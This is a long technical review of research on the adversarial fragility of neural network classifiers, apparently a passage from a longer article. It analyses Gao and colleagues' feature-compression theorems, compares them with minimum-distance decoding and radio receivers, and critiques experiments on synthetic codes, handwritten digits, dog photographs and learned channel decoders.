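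When a single linear layer can separate the data, long training with gradient descent on cross-entropy makes its weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator. This separator has the smallest total squared weight of all solutions in which the correct score exceeds every other by at least 1. In Theorem 1 with d = 3,072, multiplying the codewords by about 1.2/d gives weights that meet this requirement with a total squared weight of about 1.4, so the maximum-margin total is no larger. Because the correct score must lead by at least 1, smaller weights guarantee more distant boundaries. This total puts the boundary with a typical rival at least about 33 from each point, compared with 0.48 for the interpolating network.

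This limit may not describe practical training well. Convergence is slow, and networks with several layers, or trained with other optimisers, may converge to different separators. Training on squared error with targets of 1 and 0 approaches the interpolation condition, but the last few per cent of the error shrinks very slowly because it lies in directions where the data hardly vary.

### Reading one bit out of many

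Theorem 6 has only two classes, but exponentially many points. Gao and colleagues take every vector z of d entries that are each +1 or −1, and multiply it by a random d × d matrix A with standard normal entries. The result is 2ᵈ points

x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_d a_d,

where a₁ to a_d are the columns of A. The label of x is the last entry of z. The network has two outputs. The output for the right class must be exactly +1, and the other exactly −1.

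Changing any of the first d − 1 entries of z leaves the label unchanged, so it must also leave the network's outputs unchanged. The weights must therefore be perpendicular to a₁, …, a_{d−1}, and their dot product with a_d must be 1. Only the last row of A⁻¹ satisfies these conditions. As in Theorem 1, the network uses only one component, here the part of a_d that is perpendicular to all the other columns. This part has length |R_{d,d}|, where R now comes from the QR decomposition of A.

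A perturbation of length 2|R_{d,d}| in this direction reverses the sign of both outputs, and half that length reaches the boundary. The network's margin is therefore |R_{d,d}| at all 2ᵈ points, for any d.

Gao and colleagues prove that points with different labels are at least α√d apart, for some positive constant α that they do not calculate, so the decoder's margin is at least α√d/2. A count of the possible closer pairs suggests that, for d above about 100, the nearest points with different labels almost always differ only in the last entry of z. These points are 2‖a_d‖ ≈ 2√d apart, so the decoder's smallest margin is about √d, and the robustness ratio is again |Z|/√d.

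A small example has the columns a₁ = (5, 0) and a₂ = (3, 1):

| Entries of z | Point x | Label | Network's margin | Decoder's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (8, 1) | +1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| −1, +1 | (−2, 1) | +1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| +1, −1 | (2, −1) | −1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| −1, −1 | (−8, −1) | −1 | 1 | 3.16 |

The network's score is just the second coordinate. The decoder also uses the first coordinate, and its boundary zigzags between the four points.

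### The same trade-off in radio receivers

The network in Theorem 6 is what radio engineers call a zero-forcing receiver. Many wireless systems have several antennas at each end. If d antennas each transmit +1 or −1 at the same time, each receiving antenna picks up a different mixture of all d signals. The receiver gets Az plus noise, where A contains the strengths of the paths between the antennas.

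A zero-forcing receiver multiplies the observation by A⁻¹ and takes the sign of each entry. This removes all interference from the other antennas but amplifies the noise. For the last signal, the noise strength changes from σ to σ/|R_{d,d}|, and the receiver makes an error with probability Φ(−|R_{d,d}|/σ). The maximum-likelihood receiver instead compares the observation with Az for every possible z and chooses the z whose Az is nearest, so it is the minimum-distance decoder for this codebook.

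With σ = 1, the zero-forcing receiver gets the last signal wrong with probability exactly 1/4 for every d, averaged over random matrices. An error occurs when the noise exceeds the absolute value of R_{d,d}, and both are standard normal draws. The maximum-likelihood receiver improves as antennas are added, because each receiving antenna provides another measurement of every signal. With 64 antennas at each end, its average error probability for the last signal is below one in a billion.

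In exchange, the zero-forcing receiver needs much less computation. It requires one matrix inversion, while a direct search for the nearest of 2⁶⁴ codewords is infeasible. Sphere decoding shortens the search by considering only codewords within a certain distance of the observation. Gao and colleagues take the distribution of R from two papers on this method, one of which has their co-author Weiyu Xu as first author. Yi and colleagues also cite sphere decoding as a precedent for their defence, because it accepts a result only if the remaining noise is small enough.

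Zero forcing is a design choice in a radio receiver. For a linear network on Theorem 6's data, there is little alternative.

### The limit on linear classifiers

A shorter version of the paper, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), describes the exact outputs of +1 and −1 as perfect classification. But a classifier labels every point correctly as long as each score has the right sign. Calculations that, again, are not in either paper show that a linear classifier meeting only this weaker requirement cannot do much better.

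A flat boundary that separates two classes of points also separates their convex hulls, the smallest convex regions that contain each class. The smallest margins on the two sides can add up to at most the distance between the hulls, so for any perfect linear classifier, at least one class has a smallest margin of no more than half that distance.

In the four-point example, one hull is the horizontal segment from (−2, 1) to (8, 1), and the other is the segment from (−8, −1) to (2, −1). The hulls are 2 apart, so no linear boundary can have a smallest margin above 1, and the interpolating network achieves that margin. The decoder does better because its boundary can bend, so the obstacle here is linearity itself, unlike in Theorem 1.

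In higher dimensions, half the distance between the hulls is the length of the shortest vector of the form

a_d + s₁a₁ + … + s_{d−1}a_{d−1}, with every sₖ between −1 and 1.

Without the limits on sₖ, the shortest length would be |R_{d,d}|, the margin of the interpolating network. The limits usually matter when d is large, because about 29% of the coefficients in the unrestricted solution lie outside them. The best linear classifier can then have a somewhat larger margin than the interpolating one by letting the other entries of z affect its score without changing the sign. A rough estimate from the singular values of random matrices suggests that the best classifier's smallest margin grows no faster than √(ln d). For d = 3,072, this gives an upper bound of about 3, compared with about 55 for the decoder.

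Theorem 6 is therefore stronger evidence than Theorem 1 of a real gap between linear networks and the decoder, because the gap remains under any training method that produces a perfect linear classifier. But the argument does not apply to nonlinear networks, whose boundaries can bend as the decoder's does.

### Deeper networks and other data

Theorem 4 extends the first result to linear networks of any depth and to data of the form xᵢ = G_t⋯G₁vᵢ, where vᵢ is a random vector and each G is a random d × d matrix whose entries have variance 1/d. Extra linear layers make no difference, because their product is still a single matrix, and the interpolation condition again forces it to be the inverse of the data matrix. The decoder's margin still grows like √(d/2), and Gao and colleagues bound the attack by a constant that may depend on the number of matrices but not on d. The actual attack is shorter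 than this bound, because each G multiplies the one component that the network uses by about 1/√d. With a single G, the robustness ratio is therefore closer to 1/d than to 1/√d.

Theorem 5 drops the interpolation condition. In any linear network, each output is the dot product of the input with a fixed vector, which Gao and colleagues call a probing vector. To change the label from i to j, an attacker only has to change the input within the plane spanned by the two probing vectors, and the required length is at most

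|pᵢ·x − pⱼ·x| / ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖.

This is the distance formula for linear scores, and the distance it gives is never more than the length of the input's projection onto the plane.

Theorem 5 holds for both robust and fragile classifiers. If all codewords have the same length, the minimum-distance decoder needs no biases and its probing vectors are the codewords. The input cᵢ then lies entirely in the plane, and the bound is the full length of the codeword. A network is fragile only if little of the input lies in the plane, and the theorem does not establish when this happens.

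### Nonlinear networks

Theorem 7 covers nonlinear networks in a small neighbourhood of a point x, where each output is almost linear. Let x + x₁ and x + x₂ be the nearest points of two classes. Gao and colleagues compare the points x + εx₁ and x + εx₂ for a small ε. The step from the first to the second is ε(x₂ − x₁). An attacker needs only the projection of this step onto the plane spanned by the gradients of the two relevant outputs, because the projection changes those outputs by the same amounts as the full step.

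If both gradients and x₂ − x₁ are independent vectors of standard normal entries, the squared length of x₂ − x₁ is about d, while that of its projection onto the plane spanned by the gradients averages 2. The attack is then shorter by a factor of about √(d/2). But independence is a strong assumption, because training adjusts a network's outputs to respond to the differences between classes. If the gradients were independent of those differences, a step towards one class would be as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Theorem 7 also concerns matching two outputs near x, which need not change the label.

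To get from small neighbourhoods to whole perturbations, Gao and colleagues compare two paths. Let x₂ be an input of class 2, x₁ the nearest point of class 1, and g the score of class 2 minus the score of class 1. The straight path from x₂ to x₁ has length L = ‖x₁ − x₂‖. Along it, g changes by

∫ ‖∇g‖ cos θ dγ,

where γ is the distance travelled and θ is the angle between the gradient of g and the direction of the path. An attacker who always moves directly against the gradient changes g by −‖∇g‖ per unit of distance, with no loss from the angle. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the attacker can therefore produce the same change over a path of length

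z ≈ L × |average of cos θ|.

With an average cosine of −0.1, the attacker's path is a tenth as long as the straight one. In the two-point example with (6, 0) and (2, 1), the scores are linear and the cosine is −0.36 throughout, which in absolute value equals the robustness ratio of 0.36.

Gao and colleagues use the reference distance inconsistently. In the path argument, they take the full distance L as the smallest perturbation that changes the optimal classifier's output. In Theorem 1, they use half the distance between points, which is correct for the minimum-distance decoder. The attacker can also stop as soon as g reaches zero. If g is zero halfway through its total change, the attack length and the reference distance are both halved, so their ratio stays the same. But dividing the length of the shortest successful attack by the full L would make the network appear half as robust as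 it is.

The assumption about gradients matters more. Suppose two points lie at −2 and 2 on a line, and a network's output switches steeply at 1.9. A line has only one direction, so the cosine has an absolute value of 1 everywhere and nothing is compressed, but the margin at 2 is only 0.1. The network is fragile there because its gradient is large near 1.9 and small everywhere else. Gao and colleagues call compression a necessary condition for fragility only when the gradient's length does not change dramatically, a restriction their paper's title omits.

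### The authors' case for the theory

Gao and colleagues give three reasons for the interpolation condition: an accurate classifier must give the right class its largest output, the condition simplifies the analysis, and the resulting predictions match trained networks. The first reason supports only the weaker requirement that the right class get the largest output, so the case for requiring exact outputs depends on the experiments.

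They also use Theorem 6 to challenge the view that fragility comes from non-robust features in the training data. The small component that the network uses is part of the column a_d, and the decoder uses it too. In the four-point example, this component is the second coordinate of a₂ = (3, 1). An attacker can easily overcome a difference of 1, but removing this coordinate from the data would make the points harder to separate. On their account, the column is a sound feature, and the classifier is fragile because it ignores the rest of the column.

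The public claims go further than the theorems. In a news release, the University of Iowa (2026) describes deep neural networks as "fundamentally limited when it comes to high‑dimensional data". In the same release, co-first author Ziqing Lu calls fragility "a mathematical consequence of the trained neural network performing feature compression". The theorems support the claim that a network is fragile if it relies on a small part of the difference between classes. They do not prove that training generally produces such a network.

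The paper lists as a limitation that its detailed analysis and experiments do not yet cover more general data distributions, architectures and training methods.

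## How close did trained networks come to the decoder's margin?

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, trained networks fell well short of the decoder's margin. Linear networks with 12 inputs reached about a third of it on average, and ReLU networks with 17 inputs about 15%. The experiments on handwritten digits and photographs are harder to interpret because nobody knows the optimal classifier for those data.

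*Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks* (Gao, Mudumbai and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the work, reported on ten linear networks. Later versions add a larger series of linear networks, ReLU networks and the image experiments.

### What the linear experiments measure

As in Theorem 6, the data are x = Az, and the label is the last entry of z. A linear network computes two scores, W₁·x + b₁ and W₂·x + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the rows of the product of its weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are constants. Its decision boundary, where the two scores are equal, is therefore perpendicular to W₁ − W₂.

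The measured ratio is |cos θ₁|, where θ₁ is the angle between W₁ − W₂ and a_d, the last column of A. It measures the network's robustness relative to the decoder's. Two points that differ only in the last entry of z are 2‖a_d‖ apart, so the decoder's margin is ‖a_d‖ if no point with the other label is nearer. The network's margin varies from point to point, but averaging over all 2ᵈ points cancels the contributions of the other entries of z. For a network that labels every point correctly, the average is exactly ‖a_d‖ |cos θ₁|.

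The predicted ratio, φ, is |R_{d,d}|/‖a_d‖, the share of the last column's length that a network with exact outputs can use.

The third quantity, |cos θ₂|, indicates whether training produced the network assumed in the theorem. Here θ₂ is the angle between W₁ and the last row of A⁻¹, which is the only direction W₁ can have if the outputs are exact. A value of 1 means perfect alignment.

In the earlier example with columns (5, 0) and (3, 1), the network uses only the second coordinate. The last column has length 3.16 and its second coordinate is 1, so the measured and predicted ratios are both 0.316, and the alignment is 1.

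### Linear networks with twelve inputs

For d = 12, there are 4,096 possible inputs, and Gao and colleagues trained each network on all of them without noise. The networks had one hidden layer of 3,000 units with no nonlinear step. Training used cross-entropy and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 20 passes through the data. For each run they drew a new matrix A and multiplied every column except the last by 5. They kept a run only if the network labelled all 4,096 points correctly, and continued until they had ten such runs:

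| Run | Predicted ratio φ | Measured ratio | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.245 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.779 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.590 | 0.587 | 0.997 |
| 9 | 0.148 | 0.166 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.474 | 0.994 |

In nine of the ten runs, the measured ratio was within about 0.04 of the prediction. The exception was run 7, where the theory predicted the most fragile network, with 7% of the decoder's margin, but the network's average margin was 78% of the decoder's. Its weights were almost perpendicular to the direction that exact outputs require, yet it labelled every point correctly.

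A network can do this if one of the other columns is almost a combination of the rest. If the network then gives that column's entry of z a small influence on the score, the weights turn through a large angle without changing any label. Run 7 is therefore an example of a linear classifier that is fully accurate without exact outputs. Its average margin was high, but margins at individual points may have been much smaller.

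Gao and colleagues exclude run 7 from their claim of agreement. The shorter version of the paper reports the same ten runs with the same figures, but its caption reads "All these properties are verified in the 10 experiments". It predicts equal ratios only for networks with an alignment close to 1.

In a larger series of 50 runs, 20 networks reached full training accuracy, and 18 of those had an alignment above 0.9. For these 18, the measured ratio averaged 0.3645 and the predicted ratio 0.3280. The average absolute difference between the two was 0.0367, almost the same as the difference between the averages, so the networks were nearly always slightly more robust than predicted.

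The path of training may be one reason. The average inputs of the two classes differ by 2a_d, so gradient descent starts by turning the weights towards a_d. It then has to turn them towards the last row of A⁻¹ to classify the remaining points correctly. If training stops before the weights finish this second turn, they stay slightly closer to a_d than the theorem assumes, which raises |cos θ₁|.

### How the design affects the agreement

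Much of the agreement between the measured and predicted ratios follows from the geometry. If W₁ − W₂ points exactly along the last row of A⁻¹, the two ratios are equal by definition. Averaging only over well-aligned networks therefore selects those whose ratios are likely to agree. The more informative result is that 18 of the 20 accurate networks were well aligned, since ordinary training does not require exact outputs.

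Multiplying the other columns by 5 helps to explain this. Gao and colleagues point out that this scaling does not change the theorem's predictions, because the last column of R stays the same. But it greatly restricts which linear classifiers can be accurate. With the columns (5, 0) and (3, 1), a linear classifier can label all four points correctly with weights up to 27° from the direction that exact outputs require. If the first column is (25, 0) instead, the limit is 2.6°, because the first entry of z now moves the input so far that even a small influence on the score would override the last entry.

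The same happens in twelve dimensions. By the convex-hull argument in the previous section, the network with exact outputs maximizes the smallest margin among linear classifiers if the coefficients of an unrestricted least-squares problem all lie between −1 and 1. The scaling reduces each coefficient's chance of lying outside this range from 29% to about 2%. With the scaling, all eleven coefficients therefore lie within the range in at least 78% of draws, and in those draws the network with exact outputs is also the maximum-margin linear classifier, which long training on cross-entropy approaches. These calculations, which are not in the paper, suggest that the alignment came more from the data than from any general tendency of training.

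The scaling also helps by making ‖a_d‖ the right reference. In the small example, the point (−2, 1) is nearer to (2, −1), which differs from it in both entries of z, than to (−8, −1), which differs only in the last, so the decoder's margin there is 2.24, not the 3.16 used in the ratio. After the first column is multiplied by 5, the nearest point with the other label always differs only in the last entry, and the margin is 3.16 everywhere.

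For d = 12 without the scaling, an input would have on average about four oppositely labelled points nearer than the one that differs only in the last entry. With the scaling, the chance that any input in a codebook has such a point is below 1 in 5,000. The experiment therefore measures the gap to the decoder correctly for these data, but they are a special case in which the feature that determines the label is much weaker than the others.

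### Which runs count

Thirty of the 50 networks did not reach full accuracy, and excluding them probably changed the average. When φ is small, only a narrow gap separates the two classes for a linear classifier, and 20 passes through the data may not be enough to find it. The remaining runs would then tend to have larger values of φ.

For a random matrix with d = 12, φ averages 0.235, or roughly 0.8/√12, compared with 0.328 for the 18 networks. Eighteen random draws would reach an average that high only about once in a hundred times. If training had failed on exactly the 60% of draws with the smallest φ, the remaining draws would have averaged about 0.41. The observed average lies between 0.235 and 0.41, which suggests that accuracy depended partly on φ.

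The selection biases the results against the paper's main claim, because it favours matrices for which linear classifiers can be more robust. An average over all matrices would probably show a larger gap to the decoder. But the average over the selected matrices is a poor estimate of how the ratio depends on d, especially if the share of successful runs also changes with d.

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison for d = 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 17, and report that the average predicted and measured ratios match closely at each size. For unselected matrices, the predicted average would fall from 0.31 at d = 7 to 0.20 at d = 17. This range of d is too narrow to test how fast the ratio falls. Over it, 1/√d falls by a factor of 1.56, while a much slower function such as 1/ln d falls by a factor of 1.46. By d = 3,072, 1/√d would have fallen by a factor of 21 and 1/ln d by a factor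 of only 4. The claim that the gap grows like √d for linear networks therefore rests on the theorems rather than on these experiments.

In the linear experiments, fully accurate networks usually had much smaller margins than the decoder. Measuring this gap requires no adversarial attack, because both margins have exact formulas. In most cases, no linear classifier could have achieved a much larger margin on these data.

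### ReLU networks

The limit on linear classifiers does not apply to ReLU networks. If a trained ReLU network is still much more fragile than the decoder, the cause must be something else, such as the training method or the network's size.

Gao and colleagues measured how much of the step between points of opposite classes lies along the directions in which a network's outputs change. This local ratio averaged about 0.327 across 50 nonlinear networks, so an attacker could produce the same small change in the outputs with a perturbation only about a third as long as the direct step.

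This number is not a robustness ratio, because the gradient at a point does not show how far away the boundary is. A network with a low local ratio at the input might still have a distant boundary if its gradient weakens or changes direction along the attacker's path.

Comparing whole perturbations is more direct. At d = 17, Gao and colleagues report perturbations of about 0.80 and 0.76 against a reference distance of 5.19, which gives ratios of 0.154 and 0.146. A linear network with exact outputs would have an average ratio of about 0.20 at this size, although the ratio varies widely between individual matrices.

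A gradient attack, like any attack, gives only an upper bound on the network's margin. If 5.19 is half the distance to the nearest codeword with the other label, the true robustness ratio is at most about 0.15 in these cases. A better attack could only lower that ratio, so the finding that these networks were far more fragile than the decoder does not depend on the quality of the attack.

Agreement between the theory and the attack supports the theory's prediction of the margin only if the attack finds close to the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output. Suppose the theory predicts a perturbation of 0.8 and an attack finds one of 0.8, but the network's true margin is 0.4. The match would then show that the theory describes the path of this attack, not that it predicts the margin. A verifier or an exact solver could find the true margin of a small enough network, and the inputs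 here have only 17 coordinates.

The training data also leave it unclear why the networks were fragile. The data contain no noise, so moving a network's boundary further from the codewords doesn't improve its accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise around each codeword would make the comparison fairer. When the noise is weak, the decoder is almost Bayes-optimal, and a network whose boundary is too close to a codeword makes more errors during training.

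### Handwritten sevens

For MNIST, Gao and colleagues took five images of a 7 and blanked part of each so that it looked like a 1. They used half the distance between each original and its altered version as the reference, and compared it with the size of the perturbation that changes a trained network's prediction.

The pairs are sensible because the two images differ only in pixels that matter for the label. If the blanked image really is a 1, any classifier that labels both images correctly has a margin of at most half the distance between them on at least one of the two.

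An optimal classifier might still be unable to reach that limit. Suppose the bar of the 7 consists of 30 white pixels. Erasing it completely requires a perturbation of length 5.5, so the reference is half that, or 2.7. But if people read the digit as a 1 once the bar has faded to 40% of its brightness, an image with the other label is only 3.3 away. The limit then falls to 1.6, and dividing a network's margin by 2.7 would make the network look more fragile than it is.

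The label of the altered image is also in some doubt. A 7 without its bar may have a slant or position that is rare among handwritten 1s, so a classifier trained on MNIST may have seen few similar images. With only five images, one or two unusual ones can change the average considerably.

### Pairs of dog photographs

The ImageNet experiment uses four pairs of dog photographs. ImageNet treats breeds as separate classes, so photographs of two dogs can have different correct labels. The reference is again half the distance between the two images in a pair.

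These results are the basis for the ICLR abstract's statement that theory and experiment "match remarkably well", including for ImageNet networks. However, the printed ratios for two images in the experiments need correction, because the printed quantities give 0.059 and 0.073.

A more serious problem is that two photographs of dogs differ in many ways unrelated to breed, such as background, lighting and the animal's position. Suppose that only 1% of the squared distance between two photographs comes from breed. Copying just that part from one photograph to the other would change the second dog's breed while moving the image only a tenth of the full distance. No classifier that is right about both the original and the altered image could have a margin above a twentieth of the full distance at both. Even an ideal classifier would then have a ratio of about 0.1 if its margin were divided by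 half the distance between the original photographs.

The same example shows why a small angle term is weak evidence of a defect. An ideal classifier would ignore the background, so its gradient would be almost perpendicular to a difference that consists mostly of background. If 1% of the squared difference were relevant to breed, the cosine between the gradient and the difference could not exceed 0.1. In a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.002. Recognising a breed in any photograph requires some compression, because the classifier has to ignore the background. Compression is harmful when it discards differences that distinguish the breeds, but the distance between two arbitrary photographs cannot show whether this has happened.

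The path argument could still usefully describe how attacks work on these networks, and agreement on a few pairs would support it. But the angle between the gradient and the direct path comes from the trained network, so the calculation does not predict a network's robustness from the data alone.

The ImageNet ratios do not measure how much more robust a network could have been, because half the distance between two photographs is not the margin of any known optimal classifier. One could test the causal claim in the paper's title by changing how much a network compresses while keeping the task the same, and measuring whether its margin changes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, 2025) gives separate support for some connection between compression and fragility. It concludes that vulnerability can be a by-product of how networks compress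 their internal representations, and presents this as a complement to explanations based on the data or the architecture.

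## Do networks fall short on images and radio signals whose true distribution is known?

Researchers know the optimal classifier when they generate the data themselves, but nobody knows it for real photographs. They have generated artificial faces and digits, as well as radio signals, whose codewords engineers choose. In both settings, networks that made few errors under random noise were easier to attack than at least one other classifier for the same task.

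### Artificial faces and digits

Richardson and Weiss built fifteen two-class image datasets in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020). For the twelve face datasets, they split photographs of celebrities by an attribute such as smiling, fitted a separate probability model to each group, and drew new images from the two models. The other three datasets use pairs of MNIST digits. Because they know the probability density of each class, they can compute the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its accuracy is close to 100% on all fifteen datasets.

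Each class is a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and each cluster produces images of the form

x = μ + Az + n.

Here μ is the average image of the cluster, z contains ten standard normal numbers for faces and six for digits, A converts them into changes to the image, and n is a little independent noise in every pixel. A cluster is therefore like a thin, flat sheet in the space of all images, and many sheets together can approximate a curved surface. The digit models have 25 clusters per class, and the face models have one cluster for every thousand photographs.

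The artificial faces are somewhat blurred but share much of what distinguishes real ones. Networks trained on them were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs.

### When the optimal classifier is robust

Richardson and Weiss prove that the optimal classifier is robust if the clusters are sufficiently alike and those within a class are well separated. The pixel noise must have the same standard deviation σ in every cluster, and every matrix A must have the same singular values, so that all the sheets spread equally far. As σ shrinks, the optimal rule becomes choosing the class with the nearest sheet, which is minimum-distance decoding with sheets in place of codewords. By the triangle-inequality argument used earlier for codewords, almost every image then has a margin of at least half the smallest distance between sheets of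 different classes. The number of pixels does not appear in the result.

The optimal classifier is fragile if one class has almost no variance in some direction while the other varies in every direction, as explained earlier for unequal covariances. Moving an image from the first class slightly in that direction is then enough to make the second class more likely.

Richardson and Weiss made a symmetric version of each dataset, with σ = 0.01 in every cluster, and an asymmetric version, with an extra cluster of σ = 0.5 in each class. For male versus female faces, the average size of the perturbation that changed the optimal classifier's output was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. For the digits 0 versus 6, it was 3.0 in the symmetric version and 0.5 in the asymmetric one. On faces, perturbations averaging less than 1.5 are almost invisible, while those of about 3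 visibly change the image.

The symmetric result agrees with the theorem. Images in the male and female dataset are an average of 6.2 away from the nearest sheet of the other class, and half of that is 3.1.

### What the trained classifiers learned

Richardson and Weiss then trained three kinds of classifier on the symmetric datasets. One was a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image. Another was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the largest margin. The last was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF), whose score is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on training images. The average lengths of the successful attacks on five of the datasets were:

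| Dataset | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On these three face datasets, the network tolerated about a quarter of what the optimal classifier tolerated. On the digits, it tolerated 62% and 70%. These gaps are much smaller than a factor of √d, which would leave the network with under 4% of the optimal classifier's tolerance on 784-pixel images.

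The network labelled 98% to 100% of unperturbed images correctly in all fifteen datasets. The linear SVM labelled 100% correctly, but on two of the face datasets its margin was only about an eighth of the optimal classifier's. Accuracy on unperturbed images does not measure this difference, because in a direction that leads off the sheet, even a boundary 0.86 away is 86 standard deviations of pixel noise from the image, too far for the noise to carry the image across it.

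Making the network wider or deeper did not help, and neither did training on up to a million images. Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the output near each training image. Only one setting gave a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

Richardson and Weiss also ran a simpler test in which each class is a single face image plus isotropic Gaussian noise in 49,152 dimensions. The minimum-distance decoder is exactly Bayes-optimal for these data, and fooling it takes a large, visible change. A network trained on the same data was vulnerable to small perturbations, although they illustrate this with example images rather than measured margins.

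### How robust were the RBF machines?

The RBF machines reached 61% to 90% of the optimal classifier's average in the table. Their score has the same form as the optimal rule for classes made of several clusters, with training images as the cluster centres, so they started with a suitable kind of boundary. The width of the bumps also mattered. Richardson and Weiss chose the narrowest bumps that still gave high accuracy, and their paper reports that very wide ones make the machine behave like a linear SVM.

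The comparison probably makes these machines look better than they are. Their accuracy on the artificial faces was between 86% and 100%, so some were less accurate than the optimal classifier. The attack also failed on many images. In the eyeglasses dataset, the RBF machine still labelled 22% of images correctly after an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A successful perturbation always exists in that case, because the attacker can replace the image with one from the other class, so the attack must have failed to find one. The averages include only successful attacks, and even those may not have found the smallest perturbation.

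A better attack could only reduce the convolutional network's measured margin, so the result for that network does not have this weakness. For the optimal classifier, the theorem independently supports the measured values.

On real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it again took larger perturbations to fool RBF machines than convolutional networks. But on CIFAR-10 the RBF machines' accuracy was 7% lower on average, and nobody knows how robust an equally accurate classifier could be.

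These experiments bear on the dispute about non-robust features. Richardson and Weiss contrast them with work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who built a dataset meant to lack such features and found that a network trained on it was robust. The symmetric datasets allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust, yet every convolutional network trained on them was fragile. The experiments used small networks typical of 2020, so the margins are weak evidence about newer architectures. *SynBench* (2022) later applied a related idea to pretrained networks, using Gaussian classes for which the adversarial Bayes classifier has an exact formula.

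### The margin of a Hamming code

In radio, the codewords are known exactly, so engineers can calculate the optimal margin before training a network. The (7,4) Hamming code turns four message bits into seven transmitted bits, which gives 16 codewords. *DeepNcode* (2024), a paper on protecting the stored weights of neural networks, states that any two codewords of a Hamming code differ in at least three positions, and that every binary word of the same length that is not a codeword is one bit flip away from exactly one codeword.

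Suppose the transmitter sends each bit as +1 or −1. Each position where two codewords differ then adds 2² = 4 to their squared distance. The nearest codewords differ in three positions, so they are √12 = 2√3 ≈ 3.46 apart, and the minimum-distance decoder's margin at each codeword is √3 ≈ 1.73. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving those three coordinates to zero, halfway between the two codewords. Under the bound from Pang and colleagues, the smallest margin for any 16 codewords of this energy is at most 1.93, so the Hamming code achieves 90% of the maximum.

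A decoder that needs less computation first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 and then corrects a single flip. An attacker can defeat it by moving two coordinates past zero, which flips two bits. Its margin is √2 ≈ 1.41, or 82% of the minimum-distance decoder's, so even a classical decoder can lose some robustness by discarding information.

### Learned decoders with the optimal error rate

Searching all the codewords is infeasible for long codes, whereas a trained network needs only a fixed number of steps. Gruber, Cammerer and colleagues (*On Deep Learning-Based Channel Decoding*, 2017) trained networks to decode 16-bit codes with eight message bits, which gives 256 codewords. They added fresh Gaussian noise to every codeword at each pass through the data.

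With enough units and training, the networks matched the bit error rate of the optimal MAP decoder, both for polar codes, which follow a simple construction rule, and for codewords chosen at random. A network needs some noise in training to learn to handle it, but too much noise prevents it from learning the code.

Gruber and colleagues divided the network's bit error rate by the optimal one and averaged this ratio over 20 noise levels. With network size and training fixed, the ratio grew exponentially with the number of message bits. Networks trained on part of a polar code could decode some of the codewords left out of training, but networks trained on part of a random code could decode none of them. *On the Design and Performance of Machine Learning Based Error Correcting Decoders* (2024), a later analysis of four neural decoders, also questions whether such decoders are viable for short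 and medium codes.

All these error rates are for random noise, and a decoder can have almost the lowest possible error rate but a very small margin. For the Hamming code with noise of σ = 0.469 in each coordinate, the minimum-distance decoder gets about 840 blocks wrong in a million, where a block is one transmitted codeword. If the decoder is altered to give a wrong answer inside a ball of radius 0.2 centred 0.4 from each codeword, the margin at each codeword falls from 1.73 to 0.2. But noise lands in the ball only about 14 times in a million, because the ball occupies so little of the seven-dimensional space. A test on a million blocks could not detect the difference, because chance alone changes the number of errors by about 29.

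This example shows that matching the optimal error rate does not guarantee the optimal margin. Determining whether trained decoders have such weak spots requires attacking them.

### Autoencoder links under attack

In an autoencoder link, one neural network turns the message into a signal and another recovers the message from the noisy signal. Engineers train the two together. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked links that send four bits in seven uses of the channel, as the Hamming code does. Without an attack, the autoencoder has roughly the same block error rate as the Hamming code with minimum-distance decoding.

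The attacker does not know the message and has to send the same perturbation for every message. To design it, the attacker repeatedly draws a random message and random noise, finds a small change that makes the receiver decode incorrectly, and adds this change to the perturbation. If the total exceeds the power limit, the attacker scales it down.

To compare the autoencoder with the Hamming code, Sadeghi and Larsson designed the perturbation on one autoencoder and used it against another with a different architecture. They also shifted it randomly in time, since a real attacker may not be synchronised with the transmitter. The perturbation had about a quarter of the signal's power (6 decibels below it). It caused more errors in the autoencoder than Gaussian noise of the same power, while the Hamming link had about the same error rate under both. The Hamming link also did better than the autoencoder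 under Gaussian noise alone. When the attacker knew the receiver's weights and was synchronised, the autoencoder's block error rate rose by orders of magnitude even at low attack power.

Sadeghi and Larsson did not design an attack for the Hamming decoder, but we can estimate roughly what such an attack could achieve from the decoder's geometry. A perturbation with a quarter of the signal's energy has length 1.33, which is less than the margin of 1.73, so it cannot cause a decoding error without noise. With noise of σ = 0.469, an attacker who knew the message could push the signal towards one of the nearest other codewords and raise the block error rate from 0.08% to at least 19%.

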